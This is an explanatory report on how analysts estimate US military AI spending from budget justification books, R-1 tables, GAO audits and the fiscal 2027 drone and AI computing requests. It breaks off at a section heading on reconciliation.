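# Measuring military AI investment from public defense budgets and contract records

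## How the US defense budget is documented

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence (AI) in forms that include university research, software licenses, data centers and self-steering drones. None of the large military powers publishes a complete account of what this costs, so analysts estimate military AI investment from records that governments produce for other reasons, mainly budget requests and contract notices. The United States publishes far more of these than its rivals do. As a result, most estimates concern the Pentagon, and comparisons with China rely on far fewer Chinese records. People use the estimates to argue about who leads in military AI and whether an arms race is under way. How reliable the estimates are depends on what the budget documents contain, and reading those documents takes some practice.

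The cover pages of US defense budget documents can confuse a newcomer because the Department of Defense has two names. It has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 5, 2025, according to *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research staff. Both names, and "the Pentagon", refer to the same body.

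### From request to payment

The Joint Staff, which supports the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has its own office for data and AI. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress to give that office $14.5 million for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026.

Congress then passes the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and approves sums for programs but supplies no money. A second law, the defense appropriations act, provides the money. The president signed the 2026 appropriations act on February 3, 2026, four months into that fiscal year. During such gaps, stopgap laws fund the Pentagon, generally holding programs to the previous year's level and forbidding new ones.

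The Joint Staff's line belongs to a large account for defense-wide research. Congress gave that account $35.25 billion and took $238 million back in another section of the same act, according to OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide*, a page that republishes White House funding documents. The Joint Staff's line fell 0.7 percent to $14.398 million, and the cut is probably its share of that general reduction.

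The White House then apportions the money, which releases it for the department to use. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) approved a seventh version of the apportionment for this account on August 26, 2026, near the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon can obligate money only after apportionment, by signing a contract or placing an order, and contract databases begin recording the money at that point. The Pentagon has two years to obligate research funds, in this case until September 30, 2027. The outlay, or payment, follows as contractors deliver and send their bills, and federal law keeps the account open for five years after the obligation deadline to settle old obligations. Money requested in mid-2025 could therefore still be paid out in 2032, so a budget request does not show what the Pentagon spent.

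The Pentagon can also move money between programs during the year, a practice known as reprogramming. It measures these moves against a baseline table, the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026). For 2026, Congress set the dollar threshold for prior approval at $15 million, in guidance that the Senate Appropriations Committee published. Moves below the threshold generally need no prior approval, so a small AI program's final funding may differ from the enacted figure.

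The fiscal 2027 process has also run late. The White House sent Congress an outline on April 3, 2026, and the Pentagon followed with line-by-line detail on April 21. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had enacted neither the authorization nor the appropriations law by September 3, four weeks before the fiscal year began. The House had passed its authorization bill, and a House committee had reported an appropriations bill.

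### Accounts, tables and books

Congress grants defense money in separate appropriations, each with its own purpose. Three matter most for AI. Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) pays for developing military technology. Procurement buys finished equipment. Operation and maintenance (O&M) pays for running the forces, including fuel and many software subscriptions. O&M money usually expires after one year and most procurement money after three. A single AI product can draw on all three appropriations, with RDT&E paying for the prototype, procurement for the servers, and O&M for the yearly license. Most analysts read the RDT&E documents, which have the most detailed descriptions, so they see the prototype stage best.

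The Department of War's budget page has a summary table for each appropriation: the R-1 for RDT&E, the P-1 for procurement and the O-1 for O&M. The department's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) has one row for each program element (PE), the numbered unit in which the Pentagon requests research money. Each row has a title, a number, a security marking and the amounts for three years, but no description of the work. The amounts in the 2025 column, headed "Actuals", are total obligational authority, which is the amount the department may commit, not cash paid out.

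For descriptions of budget lines, readers have to turn to the justification books, in which the Pentagon defends each line to Congress. The Joint Staff's entries are in volume 5 of the defense-wide RDT&E set, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026). That file has a machine-readable copy of its contents attached, which helps with searching thousands of pages by computer. The copy occasionally contains more than the printed page. For one Joint Staff program on command and communications, it includes a paragraph on fiscal 2025 work that the printed entry lacks.

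The Pentagon sorts RDT&E work into eight budget activities. The definitions below condense those in Sargent (2022), *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, and the amounts come from the Department of War's R-1 table.

| Code | Budget activity | What it pays for | Fiscal 2027 request, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Study of fundamentals with no product in mind | 2.1 |
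| 6.2 | Applied research | Work toward a recognized military need, short of developing a system | 6.1 |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Subsystems and demonstration models for experiments | 17.4 |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes in realistic operating conditions | 103.8 |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering before full-rate production | 48.3 |
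| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, laboratory upkeep, studies | 13.6 |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in service or approved for full production | 132.8 |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programs | Developing, buying and maintaining software from one fund | 2.0 |

Another $17.5 billion sits in a separate fund for the Golden Dome missile shield, which has its own categories.

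The Pentagon counts only the first three activities as "science and technology", and they make up about 7 percent of the request. Much of the rest has little to do with research in the academic sense. The largest item in activity 6.7 is a $41.8 billion program to strengthen industrial supply chains, including strategic materials, batteries and castings. Activity 6.8 is a pilot created because software fits the old sequence badly. Programmers develop, release and repair a product at the same time, and under the ordinary rules those tasks can fall under different appropriations. The pilot lets one fund cover them, though it remains less than 1 percent of RDT&E.

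### Reading a program element number

The Joint Staff's AI office has the program element number 0305248J. The first two digits, 03, place it under intelligence and communications, one of the major programs in the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan. The next five digits identify the particular element, and the final letter identifies the organization, here the Joint Staff.

Program element numbers that begin with 06, for research and development, are more informative because their third and fourth digits usually match the budget activity. For example, 0601601A, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Basic Research", consists of the codes for research and development (06) and basic research (01), a serial number (601) and the code for the Army (A). One exception is 0604122D8Z, a command-and-control program under the Secretary of Defense's office. Its third and fourth digits (04) indicate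 prototypes, but the Pentagon requests its 2027 money under management support.

### One entry, field by field

The Department of War's book has a five-page entry for program element 0305248J, titled "Joint Staff Office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer". This office works with the Pentagon's central AI organization, the larger and similarly named Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The R-1 still lists the element as "Joint Staff Office of the Chief Data Officer (OCDO) Activities", so a search of the R-1 for "artificial intelligence" would miss it.

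The entry opens with a cost table that shows $12.5 million for 2025, $14.4 million for 2026 and $67.0 million for 2027, rising to $85.5 million in 2031. The total cost column reads "Continuing", which means the Joint Staff plans no end date. An analyst can see a trend in this row, but the 2026 figure is an appropriation, the 2027 figure is a request, and everything later is a plan that Congress has not voted on.

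According to the mission description below the table, the office is to improve how data flows between the Joint Staff, the regional commands and the armed services, and to lead on "data governance, analytics, and artificial intelligence". Text searches rely on passages like this one, which shows that AI is part of the office's job but not how large a part.

The program change summary compares the new request with the Pentagon's plan from a year earlier. That should make it the most revealing field, but it is nearly useless this year because the previous budget contained no projections for 2027. The table lists the old plan as zero and the entire $67.0 million as "Other Adjustment", so a reader cannot tell whether the Joint Staff had long intended to more than quadruple the program or decided to do so last winter.

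Next the entry divides the element into projects. This element has only one, a dashboard to support decisions by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and it receives all the money. Larger elements may have a dozen projects with a separate sum for each, so an analyst can count one project and exclude another.

The planned work for 2027 falls under four headings:

- automating the paperwork behind orders that send forces abroad
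- combining live maps and intelligence for the crisis team in the Pentagon's command center
- making the records of the military requirements process easier to search
- building a "War Data Platform" on which the staff and companies can try out AI tools

None of the four items has its own figure. Most of them are data infrastructure and office automation, and the last is the most plainly about AI. A short statement attributes the increase to the platform and to continued automation, again without giving an amount for each. An analyst could defend counting all $67.0 million as AI, or only some unknown part of it.

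Contract information comes last, under "Acquisition Strategy". The Joint Staff writes that it will follow the Pentagon's rules for buying software and will use contractors for engineering and design. It names no company, contract number or award date. Entries for large weapons often include an additional exhibit listing contractors and contract types, but this entry has none, so these five pages aren't enough to trace the money to a particular contract.

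The figures can also contain errors. According to a note in the next entry of the same volume, a data entry error swapped the 2026 amounts of two projects, $18.0 million and $7.4 million.

### Discretionary and mandatory money

The R-1 has two columns for the 2027 request. Discretionary funding comes from the yearly appropriations acts described above. Mandatory funding comes from other laws, such as those that fund federal benefit programs. Since 2025 the Pentagon has also received mandatory funding through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by simple majority. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding and $350 billion in mandatory funding, according to the Department of War's *Overview* (2026). Mandatory funding makes up $124.9 billion of the $343.7 billion requested for RDT&E, or 36 percent.

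That share depends on a reconciliation law that Congress had not passed when the Pentagon made its request. Most of the money sought for drones and for AI computing infrastructure across all appropriations, not only RDT&E, is mandatory. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said in April 2026 that mandatory money suited one-time increases and gave the department "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds".

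Mandatory money is also harder to trace once Congress has granted it. An ordinary appropriations act comes with a statement that ties its provisions to budget lines. The Congressional Research Service points out that the reconciliation law of 2025 provided about $152 billion for defense with no such statement. The Pentagon worked out the allocation itself, and the result appears in the R-1 as a "spend plan". For defense-wide research in 2026, the request was a fair guide to discretionary funding but a poor one to mandatory funding. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 President's Budget* asked for $33.9 billion in discretionary money, and Congress enacted $35.0 billion. The same request included $8.9 billion in mandatory money, but the spend plan now shows $23.6 billion.

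### Why AI is hard to count

The Pentagon organizes its budget documents by which organization will hold the money and which system or activity the money will fund, because Congress wants to know both. AI does not fit neatly into these categories because it is usually a capability inside something else, such as a radar, a logistics database or a training simulator, and the documents list the cost of the whole system.

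For example, the entry after the Joint Staff's AI office covers joint military training. Its largest project, at $62.7 million for 2027, modernizes the simulations used in big exercises. One of the project's six lines of effort is "AI-powered Capability Development". The plans include an AI commander for the simulated enemy, AI tools that write exercise scenarios, and links to the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform from the company Palantir. The Department of War gives no sum for that line of effort. Counting the whole project as AI would overstate AI spending, but excluding it would omit work that is plainly AI.

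Far larger sums for AI can also appear under titles that don't mention it. The command-and-control element with the misleading digits, 0604122D8Z, is called "JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities", after the Pentagon's plan to connect commanders and sensors across the services. Its request for 2027 is $2.1 billion, up from $569 million in 2026. PubKGroup's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027 to Move Beyond ‘Fragmented’*, a digest of a DefenseScoop news report, describes a request of more than $2 billion for command-and-control licenses and support, including over $1.5 billion for wider access to Maven. This is probably the same budget line. If so, the R-1 lists one of the Pentagon's largest purchases of AI software as research management support.

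Titles can also mislead in the other direction. Three Army research elements with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their names received a total of $68.2 million in fiscal 2026. All three are blank for 2027 in the Department of War's R-1. The table gives no reason, and the Army may have ended the work or moved it into elements named after vehicles, networks or missiles. An analyst who identified AI funding by title would report that the Army had cut this research to zero.

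## The Pentagon's own AI totals and project inventory

The Pentagon should be able to count its AI spending better than outsiders can, because it can ask the people who run each program what the money is for. In some years it has announced an AI total with its budget request, and in April 2021 it gave Congress an inventory of the budget accounts in which it had found AI work. Both are poor guides to spending trends, because the Pentagon keeps changing what the totals cover and the inventory had no total.

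### The announced totals

The Pentagon named two programs in its early totals. Project Maven, begun in 2017, uses AI to extract intelligence from the large volume of data the Pentagon collects. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), founded in 2018, was meant to speed up AI adoption across the department, and the CDAO succeeded it in 2022. This history comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

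The table covers the requests for fiscal 2021 to 2027, except 2025. It also has the autonomy totals for 2021, 2026 and 2027.

| Fiscal year | Heading | Request, $ billion | What it covered | Break in the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI | 0.84 | JAIC, Project Maven, early "pathfinder" projects, some other spending | |
| 2021 | Autonomy | 1.7 | Faster maneuver in contested areas, teaming of people and machines | |
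| 2022 | AI | 0.87 | JAIC and some other spending to develop or buy AI | None apparent |
| 2023 | AI | No figure | | Series interrupted |
| 2024 | AI | 1.8 | AI research and development, with joint command and control listed separately at 1.4 | Possibly a wider count than in 2022 |
| 2026 | AI | No figure | | Series interrupted |
| 2026 | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 13.4 | Systems in the air, on land, and on and under the sea | Heading now includes remotely operated systems |
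| 2027 | AI and joint command and control | 58.5 | Mostly computing infrastructure | Merges two headings that were separate in 2024 |
| 2027 | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | Same domains as in 2026, with 39.2 from a mandatory drone request | None apparent |

For fiscal 2021, the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2020) lists $0.8 billion for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy among "selected efforts" in advanced technology. The department's budget announcement gave a more exact AI figure of $841 million. The list also includes $1.5 billion for microelectronics and 5G networks, which the Pentagon described as funding "Artificial Intelligence-pacing technology" but did not count as AI. An analyst who counted autonomy as AI would get $2.5 billion for that year. Adding microelectronics and 5G would bring the total to $4.0 billion, nearly five times the official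 AI figure.

The Pentagon's early AI figures were incomplete, even under its narrow heading. A JAIC official told GAO that the requests for 2021 and 2022 covered the center's operating budget and some other spending to buy or develop AI, but not all of the Pentagon's AI investment. The center's budget for 2021 was $278.2 million, which may be about a third of that year's total.

It isn't clear what the rest was. GAO places the $874 million for 2022 inside the $14.7 billion request for science and technology (activities 6.1 to 6.3). That is hard to reconcile with the official's account, because those activities don't fund procurement, and GAO elsewhere treats the JAIC's operating budget as O&M. Without a list of the programs counted in the figure, a reader can't tell which description is right. The 4 percent increase from 2021 to 2022 is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI spending was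 growing.

The figure was then missing for one year. Elkind (2023), in *Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in 'race to achieve superiority'*, reported that the fiscal 2023 request had attached no dollar amount to AI. But Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, still spoke of "significant investments" in more mature AI and 5G programs, according to Defense One (2022), and the same request set up the CDAO. It also included $250 million for further work on 5G. The Pentagon was reorganizing its AI offices at the time, which may explain the missing AI figure.

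The Pentagon's AI total reappeared for fiscal 2024, at $1.8 billion. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's historic R&D request has billions for advanced networks, AI* (2023) reports that Hicks highlighted the sum at the budget's release. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requesting more than $3B for AI, JADC2* lists the $1.4 billion for joint command and control separately.

The 2024 total is twice the 2022 total, but the Pentagon may also have been counting more AI. The Department of Defense's *President's Budget (PB) 2024 Budget Request* (2023), a companion document on information technology (IT) and cyberspace, states that the CDAO supplies the figure for the department's total AI funding. This figure includes AI embedded in other systems, which the IT budget does not capture. If the $1.8 billion came from that wider count, some of the doubling reflects more complete counting, though nobody outside the Pentagon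 can work out how much.

The IT document contains two very different figures for AI spending. One table lists $941 million in unclassified IT spending on AI, of which $568 million belongs to defense-wide agencies, $241 million to the Army, $69 million to the Air Force and $63 million to the Navy. A chart a few pages earlier, which divides the IT and cyberspace budget by priority, shows $365,000 for AI, which rounds to 0 percent. The chart is labeled "Dollars in Millions", but its amounts add up to the right total only if they are in thousands. The figures for cloud computing also differ, with $333 million in the chart and $2.3 billion in a later table. The chart probably uses much narrower definitions of both categories.

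Subtracting the $941 million from the $1.8 billion is also not a sound way to estimate embedded AI, because the two figures may overlap only slightly. More than half of the IT budget is O&M money, whereas Elkind describes the $1.8 billion as part of RDT&E.

The Pentagon dropped its AI total again for fiscal 2026. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) has a paragraph on AI with no amount, although nearby paragraphs on microelectronics, quantum technology, directed energy and biotechnology all include one. The Pentagon calls AI "an overlaying capability that will pervade every system", which is a legitimate reason for not giving a total. Elsewhere, the overview lists AI among the key investments in the $5.4 billion budget for cyberspace operations, again without an amount.

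The 2026 overview lists $13.4 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems". A drone steered entirely by a person over radio fits that heading even if it has no AI on board, so the rise from $1.7 billion in 2021 probably reflects both real growth and a broader category. The 2027 request of $54.0 billion uses the same heading, so the 2026 and 2027 figures are at least comparable in name.

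The largest break in the totals comes in fiscal 2027, with a request of $58.5 billion. The summary chapter of the Department of War's overview assigns this amount to AI and "Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control", the current name for JADC2. Two chapters later, the overview describes it as an investment in AI alone. Measured against the $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, the request grew more than 32-fold. Adding the $1.4 billion for command and control to the 2024 figure, to match the broader heading, reduces the growth to about 18-fold.

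The merged heading explains some of the jump, but the $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure explains far more. Without that item, the 2027 request would be $12.5 billion, about four times the combined 2024 figure. With it, the request is $58.5 billion, the same as the Pentagon's entire fiscal 2024 request for IT and cyberspace.

The AI and autonomy totals for 2027 may overlap, because the Department of War includes "advanced autonomous systems" in its description of what the AI money buys. Adding them to get $112.5 billion could therefore count some programs twice.

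### Official definitions of AI

The Pentagon has had an official definition of AI throughout this period. In its 2018 AI strategy, the term means that a machine can do work that would "normally require human intelligence", such as spotting patterns, learning from experience, predicting what will happen and acting on it. The definition covers both purely digital systems and the software that controls autonomous machines. According to GAO, a senior steering group adopted it for the whole department in March 2020.

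Congress wrote a different definition of AI into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021. The act defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. Such a system perceives its surroundings, uses automated analysis to turn what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to produce options. As of September 2021, the Pentagon was still using its own definition.

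Neither definition settles what belongs in a budget total. A missile defense system that tracks an incoming rocket by radar, predicts where it will land and recommends whether to fire arguably meets every part of the law's definition, even if its software consists of ballistic equations that engineers have used for decades. Whether it meets the Pentagon's definition depends on whether calculating a trajectory "normally" requires human intelligence, and people's views on that tend to change once machines do the job routinely. A budget officer who classifies the system as AI still has to decide whether to count the radar, the interceptors or only the software.

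Pentagon organizations did not apply the definition consistently. In June 2020, the department's inspector general recommended a standard definition of AI and a process to account accurately for AI projects. Officials pointed to the steering group's decision that March, and in July 2021 they told GAO that they had closed or resolved the recommendations. GAO surveyed 39 organizations that same year, and 54 of the 61 people it contacted replied. It found no consistent definition of AI or method for identifying, tracking or reporting AI activities.

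GAO then recommended that the Pentagon set common terms for AI work. The CDAO issued a lexicon in September 2023, and officials said they would rely on a glossary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, for AI terms. GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented. Common terms probably help offices work together, but they do not determine what fraction of a radar's cost an office should report as AI spending.

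### The April 2021 inventory

Congress called for the inventory in a statement accompanying the appropriations act of December 2020. Lawmakers expressed concern about poor coordination among the Pentagon's many AI programs and directed the JAIC to list all AI activities within 120 days. For each program, they wanted the appropriation, the project and line number, current and planned funding, any partners in industry or universities, and the organization expected to take over the finished work.

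The JAIC began the inventory in January 2021 and delivered it in April. The inventory is not public, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from GAO. GAO's public report is a trimmed version of a restricted report and omits details that the Pentagon considered sensitive, including how the JAIC built the inventory.

The inventory contained 685 "project and line item accounts that include AI-related activities". C4ISRNET later described these as 685 ongoing AI projects, but an account is a budget entry that may cover several AI efforts or a much larger effort in which AI is a small part. The joint training project described earlier, with one AI line of effort out of six, would presumably count once, as would a program devoted entirely to machine learning.

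The count is also a doubtful measure of growth. In June 2021, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon to spend $874 million on artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (2021) cited officials who put the number of AI efforts at more than 600, up about 50 percent. But the JAIC had just adopted a new method that it considered better than those behind its earlier lists, so some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search rather than new projects.

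The JAIC sorted the activities into three categories, on the advice of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that Congress had created:

- core AI
- AI-enabled
- AI-enabling

GAO left out the definitions as sensitive. Presumably, core AI means work on the algorithms themselves, AI-enabled means systems that use them, and AI-enabling means the data and computing they need. The scheme is sensible, and publishing it would have been valuable. If so defined, most of the 2027 request would be AI-enabling, and a reader could compare it with the AI-enabling part of earlier budgets instead of with all AI spending.

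Only 135 of the 685 accounts came from the IT budget submission, even though the Pentagon requires its organizations to report AI projects there. The main reason is probably that the Pentagon's financial regulations exempt IT embedded in weapon systems, in the services' force structure, or in programs other than command, control and communications, on the grounds that it is hard to identify in the budget. The exemption makes sense for managing office networks, but it means that a count of military AI based on the submission omits target recognition, drone navigation and much else that the public would think of first.

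The JAIC must have found the other 550 accounts some other way. It probably found many of them by searching the text of justification books, as outside analysts do. The inventory left out classified activities and O&M activities because their justification documents had "not been fully converted into a machine-readable dataset", which suggests that the JAIC relied on searchable text. Officials could not estimate how many activities they had missed.

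The inventory omitted some O&M items, including the JAIC's own operating budget. According to the JAIC official, the announced totals for 2021 and 2022 included that budget. Because the totals and the inventory cover different spending, dividing the totals by the number of projects in the inventory would not give a meaningful average cost per project.

The inventory also gave no overall total for AI. The JAIC explained that AI has no line item in the budget documents. For the same reason, it could not identify which projects were related or addressed similar problems, although Congress had asked for the list because of complaints about poor coordination.

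### What became of the second phase

The JAIC promised to fix these problems in a second phase. It planned an "AI Inventory Portfolio Analytics Tool" on Advana, the Pentagon's central data platform, which would add the O&M activities, the classified activities and the funding. The main functions were due in December 2021. The JAIC expected to meet the remaining congressional requirements, including better data on individual contracts, by August 2022 and to keep refining the tool for two or three years.

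Early on, the official in charge of the project told GAO about difficulties that could leave Congress with incomplete information in the second phase as well. The contractor's schedule gave delivery dates but not the duration of each task, and it ended in December 2021. GAO recommended a plan covering everything needed to produce the inventory and the related budget data.

The CDAO inherited the job and told GAO that it would have such a plan by the end of 2022. After the president issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, the White House's Office of Management and Budget asked the Pentagon for a plan to capture its AI investments. The Pentagon's reply included a roadmap with activities, milestones and estimated completion dates. GAO judged this sufficient and only then closed the recommendation.

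GAO's "Closed – Implemented" status is fair, since GAO had asked for a plan and the Pentagon wrote one. The status doesn't mean the inventory is finished. GAO's account of the recommendation mentions neither a completed inventory nor a department-wide total.

GAO reviewed nine of the Pentagon's AI-related strategies and plans and found that none fully described the resources and investments involved. Five did so in part and four not at all. One JAIC official said that the Pentagon had not determined the resources when it issued the 2018 strategy. GAO recommended more complete strategies and closed that recommendation after the Pentagon published a new strategy in November 2023. In explaining the closure, GAO cited the new strategy's treatment of data, governance, performance and monitoring, but did not mention funding.

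Six of GAO's seven recommendations are closed. In the one still open, GAO recommended that the Pentagon define who is responsible for what when its organizations work together on AI. The CDAO issued a charter in November 2024, but when the Pentagon reorganized the office again in August 2025, the CDAO still had not published the directive that was supposed to define these roles. Clear roles matter for the AI totals too, because someone has to collect figures from dozens of organizations and have the authority to require them.

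### The case for and against the official figures

The best argument for trusting the Pentagon's totals is that its staff have information outsiders lack. The office that runs the joint training project, for example, should have a good idea of what it plans to spend on AI. Pentagon staff can also look at classified programs and recognize AI inside a sensor that the public documents describe only by its purpose. If the CDAO's total does include embedded AI, it covers the spending that outsiders have the most trouble finding.

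That advantage depends on the knowledge reaching the people who add up the total, and in 2021 much of it did not. The organizations disagreed about what AI was, and the central office seems to have relied heavily on the same kind of documents that outsiders read. The CDAO may have done much better since. But the totals came with no published method or list of programs, so an outsider can't check them, reproduce them or adjust them for a change in scope. An outside estimate may be cruder, but other people can find its mistakes if its author publishes the search terms.

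The Pentagon also publishes its totals to win support for a budget. The Department of War's 2027 overview follows the $58.5 billion request with a passage about winning the AI arms race. Elkind quoted an expert who said the much smaller 2024 request would help the country keep pace with China in "the arms race of our generation". This doesn't make the numbers false, but it gives officials a reason to prefer a broad category in a year when AI is a priority, and no reason to point out that the category has changed.

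The 2021 and 2022 figures can reasonably be treated as minimums, because an official close to the count said they were incomplete. The 2027 figure is harder to treat that way, because it includes command-and-control spending that may not all be AI. It may also miss AI inside weapons, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A public list of accounts, with a dollar amount and one of the JAIC's three categories for each, would resolve most of this uncertainty. Congress asked for roughly that list, without the categories, in December 2020.

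## The fiscal 2027 AI request, from headline to appropriation

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request, released in April 2026, included about $54 billion for autonomous warfare and $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. Only a small part of the autonomous warfare money was for the software that makes drones autonomous, and most of the AI and command-and-control money was for computing infrastructure. Nearly all of the first sum and more than three-quarters of the second depended on a reconciliation law that Congress had still not passed in early December.

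### Three figures near $54 billion

The Pentagon published three different figures of about $54 billion or a little more. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance initiative. All of it is in one program element, 0604539D8Z, which belongs to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The Pentagon set up this office in 2025 to test drones and the software that coordinates them.

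DAWG's full request is slightly larger, at $54.6 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The extra $1.0 billion is discretionary money in the base budget.

The third figure is the $54.0 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems" in the Pentagon's main budget overview. It covers different programs from the DAWG request, although the two amounts are nearly equal. Drone Dominance accounts for $39.2 billion of it, exactly the amount of that initiative without its counter-drone part. The other $14.8 billion is presumably for drones that the armed services develop and buy themselves.

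Slides in the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) give an even larger total, "over $74B" for drones and counter-drone technology, by adding $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems to the $53.6 billion. The additional systems include the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly with crewed fighters, and the MQ-25, a drone that refuels other aircraft.

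DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, so its request grew about 242-fold, which DefenseScoop reported as an increase of more than 24,000 percent. The increase is that large mostly because the office was new and small. Across all its organizations, the Pentagon had requested $16.5 billion for fiscal 2026, with $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone work. The $74.2 billion for 2027 is about 4.5 times that total.

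Even the 4.5-fold figure probably overstates the growth in yearly spending, because the Department of War calls Drone Dominance a "multi-year investment". Puresource News, a site that rewrites other outlets' stories, reports that DAWG would have up to five years to obligate the mandatory money. If the Pentagon spread that $53.6 billion evenly over five years, the yearly amount would be $10.7 billion.

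### What Drone Dominance would buy

The Department of War divides the request into five parts.

| Part | Request, $ billion | Share, percent | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial demand | 16.85 | 31 | Unmanned systems for use in the air, on land, and on and under the sea |
| Counter-drone defense | 14.40 | 27 | Fixed and mobile defenses and interceptors, with protection for more than 250 sites |
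| Contested logistics | 13.53 | 25 | Leased sites, thousands of modular containers, commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.50 | 8 | Software, control layers and interfaces that let drones work together |
| Force generation | 4.32 | 8 | Personnel, exercises, system integration, upkeep |

Collaborative autonomy is the only part mainly about software for autonomous behavior. One of its aims is "intent-based tasking", which presumably means that a commander states a goal and the software works out which drone does what. Its $4.5 billion is about 20 times DAWG's 2026 budget, but only 8 percent of the initiative. Contested logistics, which includes leasing storage sites and moving containers, would cost three times as much.

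Counting only the $4.5 billion as AI would be too strict. Many of the drones in the largest part will probably carry navigation or target recognition software, and the price of the drone includes it. Interceptors also need a way to track small, fast targets. But some of the collaborative autonomy money would pay for interfaces and testing that may involve no AI. The Pentagon's five categories divide the money by purpose, so they don't show how much of a drone's price is for AI.

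### Purchases with research money

The Pentagon requested the entire $53.6 billion as RDT&E, in the budget activity for prototypes, although the plans include leases, personnel and large purchases of equipment. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, the director for force structure, resources and assessment, defended the choice at the April briefing. According to DefenseScoop, he said drone technology changes within weeks and that research money lets the Pentagon buy items as long as it doesn't typically buy "a large lot of one particular thing".

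That's a reasonable argument for flexible money. But at the same briefing Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said that the more than $70 billion for drones and counter-drone systems was "all going into existing systems and technologies". The two statements are compatible, since adapting and testing an existing drone counts as development. But an analyst therefore can't treat DAWG's request as a measure of research into new technology, even though it appears in the research budget.

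The choice also distorts the wider RDT&E figures. In the Department of War's R-1 table, total funding for prototypes rises from $42.4 billion in 2026 to $103.8 billion in 2027. Almost all of that increase comes from one office, DAWG. Without it, the 2027 figure would be $49.2 billion, about a sixth more than in 2026.

Hurst added that the armed services would carry out many of DAWG's programs. If they do, contract records may list the Army or the Navy as the buyer, which would make it harder to match purchases to DAWG's budget line.

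### The $46 billion for computing

"Sovereign AI Infrastructure" accounts for $46.0 billion of the $58.5 billion requested for AI and joint command and control. The Department of War currently buys clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most large AI models, separately and as needs arise. It calls this approach inefficient and unsustainable. It wants shared infrastructure that the government owns, along with some facilities that contractors own and operate. Its plans include regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, and containerized computers that forces can take into the field.

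The Pentagon doesn't publish an amount for each of these purposes. It does divide the money by account:

- $29.5 billion in procurement for the Office of the Secretary of Defense
- $12.3 billion in O&M for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks
- $4.2 billion in procurement for DISA

The largest item in the AI request contains no RDT&E funding, so an analyst who searched only the research books, where most published estimates begin, would miss it.

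Searching the procurement table titles for "Artificial Intelligence" would find only the $4.2 billion line. The $29.5 billion is part of a line called "Major Equipment, OSD", where OSD stands for the Secretary's office. That line also includes $1.0 billion for a national security investment fund, which may invest in AI hardware among many other things.

Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* treats the $4.2 billion as the program's entire budget history. The article correctly reports that the line had no money in 2025 or 2026, and that the procurement table lists neither sub-programs nor a responsible agency. But an attachment to the Department of War's mandatory budget document names DISA as the agency and lists the other $41.8 billion, so the article's headline figure was less than a tenth of the request.

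Two smaller AI items appear beside the infrastructure request. The Pentagon asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and says publicly that the money "will accelerate disruptive capabilities". The details are classified. The R-1 lists this money under the title "Multi-Domain Joint Operations", which does not mention AI.

Another $500 million would fund "pace-setting projects" meant to speed up the use of AI across the department. These would automate work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. Their program element is called "Alpha-1 Development Activities", so a search by title would miss this money as well.

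Infrastructure accounts for $46.0 billion of the $58.5 billion, leaving $12.5 billion. If the Pentagon counted the two smaller items under the same heading, $9.6 billion is left. The command-and-control element that probably pays for the Maven licenses would account for another $2.1 billion. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also names the Joint Fires Network, a system for sharing targeting information, but gives no amount for it. About $7.5 billion, or an eighth of the headline figure, is therefore hard to assign to particular programs.

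### How much depended on reconciliation

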